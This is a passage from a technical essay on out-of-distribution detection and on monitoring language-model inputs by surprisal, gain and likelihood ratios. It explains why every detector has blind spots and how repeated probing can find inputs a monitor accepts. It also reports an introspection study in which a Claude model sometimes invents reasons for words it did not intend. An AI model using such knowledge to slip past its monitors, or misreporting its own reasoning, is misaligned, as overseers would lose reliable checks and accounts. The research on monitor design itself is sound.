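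The formula does not apply to the probabilities of text, but Le Lan and Dinh note that dividing text into units involves a similar choice. If "OK", "Ok" and "ok" each have a 2% probability of being the next word and "no" has 5%, "no" is the most probable. Converting everything to lower case combines the first three into "ok" at 6%, making it more probable than "no".

### When a better fit gives worse detection

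Li and colleagues extend their criticism of classifiers to generative models. They point out that a detector needs the ratio $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$ of the OOD density to the reference density, but a density model estimates only $p_I(x)$.

Their simplest example has reference data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and an adjustable mean $\mu$. It fits the reference data best at $\mu=0$, where flagging low-density points detects the OOD data with an AUROC of about 0.855. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the fit becomes arbitrarily bad, but the AUROC rises to about 0.921.

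The true density ranks −2 and 2 as equally abnormal, though only 2 is likely to be OOD. A model centred far to the left gives lower density to larger values, so it ranks them in the same order as the ratio does. An engineer could not choose such a model without knowing which side the OOD data lie on.

Li and colleagues then used real data, fitting a Gaussian to each class in the activations of an ImageNet classifier, as the Mahalanobis score does. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the fit to the reference data steadily worsened and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with the worst fit detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

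They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, using its denoising error as the score. The score did fairly well on wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures. The model often reconstructed texture images accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. The ability to predict local detail seems to transfer to new kinds of images here too.

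These experiments show that a model that fits the reference data well does not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. They can't show that a perfect model would fail, because none of the models was perfect, and Zhang and colleagues' calculation shows that even a very small error could ruin detection.

Another of Li and colleagues' examples applies even to an exact model. The reference data are split evenly between cats and dogs, with ten breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that captures the frequency of every breed assigns a typical dog one-hundredth the probability of a typical cat. If the goal is to detect other animals, this difference is irrelevant, and a model of the two species would work better.

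### One assumption

Le Lan and Dinh assume that the reference density is above zero for every possible input, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that it is zero for the OOD inputs that matter. Each paper discusses the other's argument, and Le Lan and Dinh attribute the different conclusions to this difference in assumptions.

In the interval example, the value 1.5 never occurs in the reference data, so its density is zero. Its density is still zero when it is recorded as $x^2$ (2.25) or $x^4$ (about 5.06), because the formula multiplies zero by a finite number. No such rewriting can give an impossible input a higher density than a possible one. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, a perfect density model would therefore separate the two sources completely in any format. Li and colleagues' two Gaussians are not a counterexample, because each gives positive density to every number.

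Le Lan and Dinh correctly reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere, but the density can still be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and a house number differs from a photograph by 30 steps in each of its 3,072 values. The noise around that photograph then gives the house number a density about $e^{-1{,}400{,}000}$ times that at the photograph. A rewriting would have to distort space enormously to reverse such a difference, and ordinary image formats are unlikely to do that.

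A perfect density model would detect an OOD input only if that input had a very low density under the reference distribution. Such a low density is plausible for house numbers and CIFAR-10, but the stand-in program's success message to the to-do list assistant does not have one, so the model would miss it.

A standard trained flow starts from a Gaussian, so it gives every image a density above zero, even where the true density is zero. Even if Zhang and colleagues are right about the data, how such a model ranks OOD inputs can still depend on the format.

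### What could settle it

Collecting more photographs would not reveal the true density of house numbers. If house numbers occupy a region $2^{3300}$ times smaller than photographs do, they would match the photographs' density even if they made up only one in $2^{3300}$ images from the reference distribution, and no collection would be large enough to distinguish that share from zero. Zhang and colleagues call their own assumption untestable.

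Researchers can test this question when they know the true density. Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution and fitted other models to 80,000 of its samples. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's internal code to zero, which moves them towards the centre of the distribution. These outliers had a higher true density than ordinary samples. A PixelCNN++ reproduced this, but an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, gave the two groups much more similar scores. A model that assigns low density to outliers is therefore not necessarily more accurate. But the researchers built these outliers to lie within the reference distribution, so the experiment can't show whether images of house numbers do.

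For real images, the most informative experiment would be to train models of very different designs on growing amounts of data and compare the densities they assign to the same OOD images. If these densities fell below those of the reference images in every design, estimation error would be the better explanation. If the designs converged on high densities, the true density would probably be high.

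There has been some progress towards a perfect density model. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) reports that its estimated log-probabilities do not depend on the particular images used for training. However, models with the same design may agree because they share a bias, and Wang and colleagues argue that a model's design may influence its estimates more than the data do in regions with few examples.

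An engineer can avoid the dependence on format without settling the dispute by dividing the reference density by the density of a background model. In the interval example, if the background is uniform in $x$, the ratio is 1.8 at the point 0.9 and 0.6 at the point 0.3. If the points are recorded as $x^4$ instead, the background densities become about 0.34 and 9.3, but the ratios are still 1.8 and 0.6.

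The choice of background determines what the detector can find. Wang and colleagues tested a ratio that used a general image compressor as the background. It raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.86 when CIFAR-10 was the reference data. With TinyImageNet as the reference data, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images only from 0.28 to 0.39, which is still worse than guessing.

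## What a pass shows when the unusual inputs are unknown in advance

An engineer who chooses a background model is guessing what the OOD inputs will look like, often with little basis. A detector that worked against any source of OOD inputs would therefore be very useful, but it is easy to prove that none exists.

### Every detector has blind spots

A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible inputs into an alarm region $A$ and a region where inputs pass. Seleznova and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose half of all inputs come from the reference distribution $P$ and half from an OOD source $Q$. The detector makes an error when a reference input falls inside $A$ or an OOD input falls outside it, so its error rate is

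$$\tfrac12\big[P(A)+1-Q(A)\big]=\tfrac12\big[1+P(A)-Q(A)\big].$$

If a source $Q$ produces inputs in $A$ no more often than $P$ does, the error rate is at least 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. Unless the detector flags every input, one such source repeats a single input that passes, and the detector's miss rate on that source is 100%.

If a camera freezes on an ordinary frame, every frame it sends passes the detector, whatever is now in front of the lens. A test on several frames together would catch the frozen camera, but it could still pass a recording of an earlier landing.

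Zhang and colleagues prove that for almost any score, no threshold can distinguish some sources from the reference distribution. They construct such a source by changing how often each input appears while keeping the frequency of each score the same. Suppose the reference distribution produces images 1 and 2 with probability 0.4 each and images 3 and 4 with probability 0.1 each, and the score is the exact surprisal. A source that produces image 1 80% of the time and image 3 20% of the time has the same mix of scores. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from both sources, so the AUROC is 0.5. The construction requires only that different reference inputs sometimes share a score, which is hard to avoid when a whole image is reduced to one number.

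They also give a continuous example, in which they draw points from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian and move each one onto the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. Each point's density under the Gaussian stays the same, so neither a density test nor a typicality test can tell the moved points from the originals. A detector that checked the difference between the two coordinates would detect the change immediately, because that difference is now always zero.

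The theorem implies that every detector fails on some source, but not that they all fail on the same one. Adding a second detector can therefore catch some of what the first misses, but the combination is itself a detector, so it also fails on some source.

### Learning from reference data alone

These proofs allow OOD sources that produce the same inputs as the reference distribution. If the two never share an input, an exact model of the reference density would separate them perfectly, but engineers can only estimate that density from a finite sample.

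Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied what an algorithm can learn from a sample of reference examples. They consider a family of pairs, each with a reference distribution and an OOD source. Detection is learnable for the family if one algorithm can get as close as desired to the best available detector on every pair, using a number of reference examples that depends only on the accuracy required.

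If the family includes every possible pair of in-distribution and OOD sources, detection is not learnable. The difficulty comes from inputs that both sources can produce. A detector should usually accept such an input if OOD inputs are rare and reject it if they are common, but the reference data don't show how common they are.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two sources never overlap. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. Without further assumptions, a detector can safely accept only inputs already in its reference data. Even if the reference distribution contained only a million equally likely images, a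 million random examples would include about 63% of them, and the detector would raise false alarms on the other 37%.

They also found that if there are only finitely many possible reference distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each one has a detector that is nearly the best possible both on its own inputs and against every OOD source in the family. They think detection can realistically succeed when OOD images differ clearly from the reference images in both content and style, but they do not expect any algorithm to work in every case.

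Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition. Their algorithm must still stop after finitely many examples, but the number may depend on the pair of sources, with no limit known in advance. This makes detection learnable in several more cases:

| Assumption about the sources | Learnable if the data needed may depend on the sources? | Learnable with a data limit known in advance? |
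|---|---|---|
| No shared inputs | No | No |
| More than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the spread of reference inputs has a known limit |
| No shared inputs, and one source has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Only if the spread of reference inputs has a known limit |
| No shared inputs, and reference inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
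| The same, and the reference distribution also has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

In the simplest case, every OOD input is known to be more than $\tau$ away from every possible reference input. The detector accepts everything within $\tau$ of any reference example it has seen, so no OOD input ever passes, even if the detector has seen only one example. More examples only reduce false alarms, and the algorithm can stop when few new reference inputs fall outside the accepted region.

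Under this assumption, a pass proves that the input did not come from the OOD source. But the engineer has to know $\tau$ and cannot learn it from the reference data. Covering the reference inputs can also take an enormous number of examples. If they fill a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length $10\tau$, it takes at least $5^{100}$ examples, or about $10^{70}$.

Assuming that the reference density is smooth also helps. Suppose the density is 0.5 at some point on a line and cannot change by more than 10 per unit of distance. It is then above zero everywhere within 0.05 of that point, so a source that shares no inputs with the reference distribution cannot produce any there. Under this assumption, Bishop's rule of accepting high-density inputs can be proved sound.

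If the engineer can assume only that the sources share no inputs, the reference data help very little. When a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error rate below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for every pair of such sources. If 1% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 0.99%, while a detector that passes every input has an error rate of 1%.

### How much a pass changes the odds

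Although no useful limit on the miss rate holds for every source, an operator can still calculate what a pass would be worth at a given miss rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $m$ the miss rate and $a$ the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 60%, a pass lowers the chance that an input is OOD from 1% to $0.006/0.9465$, or about 0.63%. Li and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability, so 60% is not unusually bad.

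If the detector passes 95% of OOD inputs and 95% of in-distribution inputs, the chance that an input is OOD is still 1% after it passes. To lower that chance to 0.1%, the detector would have to catch about 91% of OOD inputs.

An alarm is more informative than a pass. At the 60% miss rate, it raises the chance that the input is OOD from 1% to about 7.5%, so most alarms are still false.

Besides the miss rate, the operator needs to know $\pi$, the fraction of inputs that are OOD. A company that has never recorded an OOD input may not know whether $\pi$ is 1% or 0.001%.

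### Why the number of inputs matters

Even when each input that passes the detector is very likely to be in-distribution, a busy system can let through many OOD inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, the detector misses half of the OOD inputs, and its false alarm rate is 5%. Then about one passing input in 1,900 is OOD. But out of 10,000 inputs, about ten are OOD, and about five of those pass. The operator also has to check about 500 false alarms to find the five OOD inputs that the detector caught.

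If OOD inputs arrive independently, the chance of at least one miss among $n$ inputs is

$$1-(1-\pi m)^n.$$

For these 10,000 inputs, it is 99.3%. To keep it below 5%, the detector could miss only about one OOD input in 200.

Real OOD inputs often arrive together, because fog lasts for hours and a broken sensor stays broken. Suppose all ten come from a single fault, and the detector either recognises that fault every time or never does, with equal probability. The expected number of misses is still five, but there is a 50% chance of none and a 50% chance of ten. A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the same number of inputs were independent, since it may include very few separate faults.

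*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) argues that average risk is the wrong measure when a single OOD incident could destroy trust in a model, and proposes expected maximum risk instead, the largest loss expected in a sample of limited size. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and occurs on 6% of inputs, while a missed OOD input has a loss of 100 and occurs on 0.05%. The average loss per input is about 0.11 regardless of how many inputs the system processes, but the expected maximum loss rises from about 6 among 100 inputs to about 99 among 10,000. A detector may therefore be essential in a large service even if it seems unnecessary in a short trial.

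If a missed OOD input caused no more loss than an ordinary error, the worst-case loss would be about 1 with or without a detector. Vasiliuk likewise concludes that detection is essential in some conditions and redundant in others. In his analysis of popular computer vision benchmarks, in-distribution errors often made up most of the total risk, so better accuracy on ordinary inputs may reduce risk more than a better detector would.

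### When nobody chooses the source

The best defence of detectors is that these impossibility theorems assume the worst possible source. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that in the theory an adversary can pick the pair of sources, but there is no such adversary when researchers evaluate detectors in practice. They suggest studying average risk over many sources, and expect more positive results.

Averaging over sources avoids the theorem, but it requires judging which sources are likely. A detector's average miss rate over a set of sources equals its miss rate on a mixture of them, with each source weighted by its probability. This mixture can be treated as a single known source, so a density ratio is again the best score. The even spread of OOD inputs that Järve and colleagues discuss is one possible mixture.

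A detector with an acceptable average miss rate can still miss every input from some sources. Suppose it misses 5% of inputs from 90% of sources and all inputs from the other 10%. Its average miss rate is 14.5%, which may be good enough for a company with thousands of cameras that each face a different source. But an operator with one camera has a 10% chance of facing a source from which the detector misses everything, and a pass is worthless in that case.

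The defence is strongest for faults that arise independently of the detector, such as bad weather or worn sensors, when engineers have records of many earlier cases. Those records must still cover many different sources. If a detector works on 20 sources drawn at random from those it will face, the engineer can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 14% of sources. Thousands of images from the same 20 sources would not lower that figure. Benchmark datasets aren't a random sample, because researchers choose them, often somewhat arbitrarily.

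*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on OOD images that nobody had selected to fool them. The images came from ImageNet's validation set, whose 50,000 photographs are supposed to belong to 1,000 categories. An earlier project had rechecked the labels and left 2,597 images without a category. Among these, the researchers found 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a kind of fish, labelled as an electric ray. They excluded another 980 because they could not settle on a label, so the true number of OOD images may be higher.

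One study tested 21 detectors on each of eight image classifiers. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best pairing of detector and classifier missed 64.4% of the OOD images. Vision-language models, which compare images with written category names, missed at least 51%. OOD images made up 1.3% of the test images, and they would still make up about 0.9% of the images that the best classifier-based detector passed.

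These images are probably harder than most OOD inputs. People checked the photographs when ImageNet was built, which removed most of the obvious misfits and left those that resembled a real category. With one of the strongest classifiers, the best detector's miss rate was 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO, a set of OOD images that other researchers collected from outside ImageNet. Many deployed systems have a similar filter, such as a clerk who rejects unreadable scans before the network receives them, so the OOD inputs that remain are the ones that look normal, even though nobody intended this.

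If engineers fix every fault that raises an alarm, the faults that persist are the ones the detector misses, so a miss rate measured at launch will be too low for the faults that remain a year later. An attacker who can submit inputs repeatedly and see which ones pass can defeat the detector without knowing how it works, because enough attempts may reveal an input that it accepts.

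## Can a monitor tell a situational expectation from a generic prior?

A monitor for a language model could check whether the model predicted an input, as well as whether the input resembles reference data. But low surprisal alone does not show whether the model had a situational expectation of the input or only a generic prior that gives such inputs high probability in almost any context.

If Casati and Pasquinelli's objection about unsurprised pedestrians applies to machines, an absence of alarms could never show that a model had a situational expectation. But an engineer can also measure what the model predicted beforehand and how that prediction changes with the situation. Perplexity monitors leave out most of this information because they use only the probability of a text in its context.

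### Surprisal and gain

To separate the two kinds of expectation, a monitor needs a second probability for comparison. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the model gives input $x$ in context $c$, and let $p_0(x)$ be its probability under a background model, which describes inputs in general. The monitor can then compute

$$s(x\mid c)=-\log_2 p(x\mid c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x\mid c)=\log_2\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_0(x)}.$$

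The first quantity is the surprisal, measured in bits. The second can be called the gain. Each bit of gain doubles the ratio of the input's probability in this context to its probability in general.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and the background model gives it 0.0001, so the gain is about 13 bits. If "Hello" has a probability of 0.3 both at the start of this conversation and in the background, its gain is zero even though its surprisal is low. The table adds invented figures for the to-do list assistant, assuming that 95% of commands in general succeed.

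| Input | Probability in context | Background probability | Surprisal (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 13.1 |
| "Hello" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Success message after a request for 31 January | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Success message after a request for 31 February | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Error message after a request for 31 February | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

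A monitor should catch the success message for 31 February. A surprisal threshold would probably let it pass, because its surprisal is lower than that of "Hello". But its gain is negative, because the impossible date made a success message less likely than usual.

A gain near zero is harder to interpret. No probability can exceed 1, so the gain is at most $-\log_2 p_0(x)$, which is 0.07 bits for the success message. Even if the model used the date and gave the success message a probability of 1, the gain would be almost the same as if it had ignored the date.

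A large gain does not show that the model expected the input either. If the context raises the probability of a rare surname from one in 10 million to one in 1,000, the gain is 13 bits, the same as for "Paris", but the surname is still unlikely. A situational expectation requires both a low surprisal and a large gain.

The gain also depends on what counts as "in general". If the background is answers to questions about capital cities, "Paris" might have a background probability of 0.02, and the gain falls to 5.5 bits. If the background is answers to this exact question, the gain is about zero.

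### Background models in OOD detection

OOD researchers adopted the same ratio for another purpose. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that a classifier had never seen, which matters in medical diagnosis because an estimated 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to unknown species. They trained a density model on DNA from known bacteria and found that its scores depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. That share differs between bacteria but is a poor guide to which patterns a sequence contains. They found a similar problem with images when they trained a PixelCNN++ on clothing thumbnails, where an image's log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels.

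Ren and colleagues therefore treated each input as a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, and assumed that the two are independent. They trained a second model on copies of the reference data in which they had replaced some values at random, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys meaningful patterns but keeps the general statistics. If both models predict the background part equally well, it cancels:

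$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\approx\log p(x_S)-\log p_0(x_S).$$

For example, suppose every black pixel has a log-probability of −0.1 under both models. A 784-pixel image of a shirt has 600 black pixels, and its other 184 average −2 under the clothing model and −3 under the background model. An image of a digit has 700 black pixels, and its other 84 average −3 under both. The clothing model gives the digit a total of −322 and the shirt −428, so plain likelihood ranks the digit as more normal. But the log-ratio is 184 for the shirt and 0 for the digit. In the actual experiment, the ratios for digits clustered around zero and those for clothing were mostly positive.

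The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. For bacteria, the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. The bacteria test is the most realistic of the three, because Ren and colleagues used bacteria discovered before 2011 as reference data and those discovered after 2016 as OOD data. New bacteria were easier to detect if they were genetically distant from the known ones.

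Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using other OOD data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although simulated OOD data can also be used. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, object that the method has two settings to tune and works only if both models capture the background equally well. They instead use the compressed size of an image, which needs no second model.

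Morningstar and colleagues object more broadly that a ratio leaves the problem of high-dimensional likelihoods unsolved and may therefore be unreliable in other applications. This is a fair warning about badly chosen background models. But if the background model matched the real OOD source, the ratio would be the best possible score in any number of dimensions, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

### How the background changes the verdict

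Zhang and Wischik (2022) similarly defend the ratio in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They call it the principled method, of which density is a special case, and reject the view that it is a patch for density's failures. In their example, the reference data come from a standard Gaussian and the OOD data come from a much narrower Gaussian with the same centre. The OOD points have a higher average log-density under the reference distribution, which follows from basic probability and has nothing to do with neural networks.

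If the narrow Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, its density at zero is ten times that of the reference distribution. When the two sources are equally common, the best detector flags points within about 0.22 of zero, with zero itself the most abnormal. If the background is instead a constant, as in Bishop's rule, the detector flags the points furthest from zero, and zero becomes the most normal point.

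An engineer rarely knows the source of OOD inputs, so a likelihood ratio needs a stand-in for it. Zhang and Wischik show that many published detectors amount to different choices of stand-in. Bishop uses a constant, outlier exposure uses real images from elsewhere, and Ren and colleagues use distorted reference data. Another method uses a model restricted to small patches of an image, so that the ratio cancels local texture and keeps larger structure.

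Even a classifier's uncertainty fits the scheme. If $H(x)$ is the entropy of the predicted labels for $x$, flagging high entropy is the same as using the stand-in

$$p_0(x)\propto e^{H(x)}\,p(x).$$

Zhang and Wischik know of no research on what this distribution looks like, but its density has a simple bound. With ten labels, $e^{H(x)}$ lies between 1 and 10, so the stand-in can give an image at most ten times its reference density, and an image that is extremely rare in the reference distribution is also extremely rare under the stand-in. The stand-in therefore describes ambiguous images of familiar kinds much better than new kinds of object, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that uncertainty about labels is a poor sign of a new source.

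### A fine-tuned model against its base model

Companies often fine-tune a general large language model on text from one field, such as law, and the base model can then serve as a ready-made background. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability that the base model gives a text by the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. They flag text with a high ratio, because fine-tuning did little to make it more probable. If the fine-tuned model is also the deployed model, it supplies one of the two probabilities in the score.

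They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on newsgroup posts and tested them on texts from other collections. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 against short sentences from film reviews, and the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. The plain likelihood failed because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long, ordinary post gets a lower total than a short, strange sentence. Both models assign lower totals to longer texts, so the ratio largely removes this effect.

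Spam detection shows how much the choice of background model matters. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model only on legitimate messages and used three scores to detect spam. The score in the last column uses a background model fine-tuned on spam. All figures are AUROCs.

| Messages | Plain likelihood | Ratio to the base model | Ratio to a spam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
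| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

Text-message spam often contains deliberate misspellings to get past filters. The base model also assigns these low probability, so dividing by its probability removes some of the evidence that a message is spam. The assumption that OOD text is ordinary language holds better for the Enron emails. The spam model does well on all three collections, but it requires examples of spam, so the method then depends on knowledge of the OOD source.

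The ratio can also fail where a general language model seems a sensible background. Shaheen and Mendelson's feature detector beat the ratio, their baseline, on news topics. But on SNIPS and ROSTD, two sets of requests to an assistant, the ratio did slightly better than their detector with the smaller Gemma model, with AUROCs of 0.975 against 0.970 on SNIPS and 0.973 against 0.953 on ROSTD.

Short questions are also difficult because they contain few tokens to score, so Zhang, Xiao and colleagues let the specialised model answer and scored the answer too. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a mathematics model converted 30 of 50 states into 60% and back, then answered 30. With mathematics problems as the reference data and general yes-or-no questions as the OOD data, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.130 on the question alone and 0.751 on the answer given the question.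 Including the question in the calculation helped there, but it reversed the ranking for a legal model tested on the same OOD questions. The legal model's AUROC was 0.131 for the answer given the question and 0.888 when the ratio ignored the question.

These detectors all compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. A low ratio of base to fine-tuned probability shows that the text fits the specialised field better than it fits general language, but not that the model used the present situation. For example, fine-tuning could make a success message more probable simply because most commands in the new data succeed. To isolate the effect of the situation, an engineer has to keep the model fixed and change the context.

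### What a context adds to a prediction

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, did this with questions about people and places. They compared a model's probabilities for each answer $a$ to a question $q$ with and without an added context $c$. The persuasion score of the context is

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}.$$

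This is the average gain over all possible answers, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them after reading the context. An engineer can calculate it before the actual answer exists. Averaging it over many contexts gives the question's susceptibility, which measures how easily context changes the model's answer.

One of their examples asks how friendly two people are, after a sentence saying that one hugged the other. Suppose that for Susie and Alia, the model starts with a probability of 0.5 each for "friendly" and "hostile". If the hug raises "friendly" to 0.9, the persuasion score is about 0.53 bits. The model learned about Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort's rivalry in training, so for them "friendly" might start at 0.05 and rise only to 0.10, which gives a score of about 0.03 bits.

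Du and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. They used 122 kinds of question, such as a country's official language, and asked each one with 50 real and 50 invented names. In every model, contexts that mentioned the name were more persuasive than irrelevant ones for at least 95% of open questions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible to context than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions. The more often a name appeared near its answer in the training data, the less susceptible it tended to be, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

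A high score shows only that the probabilities moved. Contexts that persuaded the model to give their stated answer scored significantly higher for 59% of open questions, but for only 34% of yes-or-no questions. A follow-up paper, *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025), measures how far a context moves the probabilities towards a chosen target. For the instruction to pretend that Austria's official language is Tagalog, the target would be a distribution that favours "Tagalog". This is closer to what a monitor needs because it tests for a particular change.

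### Looking for the source of a prediction

A context can contradict what a model learned in training. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences such as "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital, telling them either to follow the context or to ignore it. They then searched for where the model represents that choice.

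In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they found a single direction $u$ in the activations after layer 16. If $h$ is the activation vector at the last token, they replaced it with

$$\tilde h=h-(u^\top h)\,u+k\,u,$$

which leaves everything except the component along $u$ unchanged. Setting $k=6$ made the model follow the context and $k=-6$ made it answer from memory, without any instruction. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both modes. By this measure, a model that they had fine-tuned for the task scored 83% with the altered activations and 95% with written instructions. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary instruction-following model, which they had not fine-tuned on the task.

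A monitor could read the component $u^\top h$ before the model answers, but this would not show whether the model used the situation or merely predicted something common. Minder and colleagues studied a choice between two answers that both depend on the prompt. The model recalls "Paris" from memory in response to the question about France, and it takes "London" from the sentence before the question. The direction distinguishes between these two sources of information, whereas a generic prior would favour the same answer to almost any question. Minder and colleagues also found that the method works best when the model can copy the answer directly from the context.

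Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied something closer to a generic prior. They counted how often each token occurs in Pythia's training corpus, which gives a prediction that ignores context. The less certain the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was, the closer its predictions came to these frequencies.

They also found "token frequency neurons" in the model's final layer, which raise or lower the score of each token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency $f_k$. In simplified form, the new probabilities are

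$$p'_k\propto p_k\,f_k^{\,a},$$

where $a$ is the strength of the effect. If "the" is 500 times as frequent as "Paris" and $a$ is 0.5, the odds of "the" against "Paris" rise by a factor of about 22. To confirm the mechanism, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how the model's loss changed. They then repeated the calculation while holding the frequency component of the scores constant. For the neurons they selected, the effect shrank substantially, so much of it had come through token frequency.

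These neurons do not simply measure how generic a prediction is. One of them brings the model's output closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, which the model would otherwise predict more often than they occur. Token frequency is also a very crude prior. The word "successfully" may be rare in general text but almost certain in a to-do list's replies, so a prediction can be far from the token frequencies and still be generic for its setting.

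Other neurons adjust confidence without changing the ranking of tokens much. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a sequence of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which the model can predict with high confidence. When they stopped one neuron from rising above its normal level during the copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less confident. Surprisal can therefore be moderate even when earlier parts of the network have made a very clear prediction.

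### Possible and impossible videos

Infants cannot say what they expected, so developmental psychologists show them two nearly identical scenes, one of which breaks a law of physics, and measure which one they look at for longer. If both scenes contain the same objects and movements, general novelty is less likely to explain a difference in looking time.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. The model's encoder turns frames into a summary, and its predictor predicts the summary of missing frames. The researchers had the model predict the summary of the next frames, then measured the distance between that prediction and the summary of the actual frames. They call this prediction error "surprise." In one kind of pair, a ball rolls behind a screen,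 and in the impossible version it never comes out.

A pair counts as correct if the impossible video has the larger average error. V-JEPA scored 98%, 66% and 62% on three benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. Untrained networks, a model that predicts pixels, and multimodal language models of the time did little better than chance. For each property, the researchers used the context length that gave the best results, so these are best-case scores.

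This design has an advantage over perplexity monitors because the prediction exists before the decisive frames arrive. The matched video also controls for inputs that are hard to predict anyway. But V-JEPA did badly when the right prediction depended on an earlier event, for example when a viewer has to remember that a cup has no bottom. On the benchmark with such events, it did no better than untrained networks on gravity and solidity. Garrido and colleagues note that the model processes clips of only three or four seconds. Its successes may therefore rely more on general regularities, such as the persistence of objects, than on the history of a particular scene.

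*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) examined V-JEPA's errors frame by frame. The error curves for possible and impossible videos looked very similar, even in a pair that every model had classified correctly. A pair counts as correct even if the average errors are 0.514 and 0.512, so noise could easily reverse the result. Noise cannot explain 98% accuracy over a whole benchmark, but it is a serious problem for a monitor judging one video. A deployed monitor also has no matched video for comparison. Garrido and colleagues found that the largest error in a video worked better than the average for judging single videos.

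### Changing the state before the input

Another way to test for expectation is to alter the model's internal state before a word appears and see whether its later response to the word changes. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, describes an experiment of this kind. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident.

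Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations at positions before the word. The model accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the different answers must have come from the altered activations. Patterns for unrelated words did not have the same effect.

This result is better evidence than a low surprisal, because the experimenter changed the earlier state directly and the later response changed with it. It does not prove that the model keeps a record of what it intended, since the added pattern may only have made "bread" seem to fit when the model looked back at the conversation. The experiment also tested words in the model's own reply, whereas an input monitor has to assess text from users and other programs.

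### What a monitor would have to show

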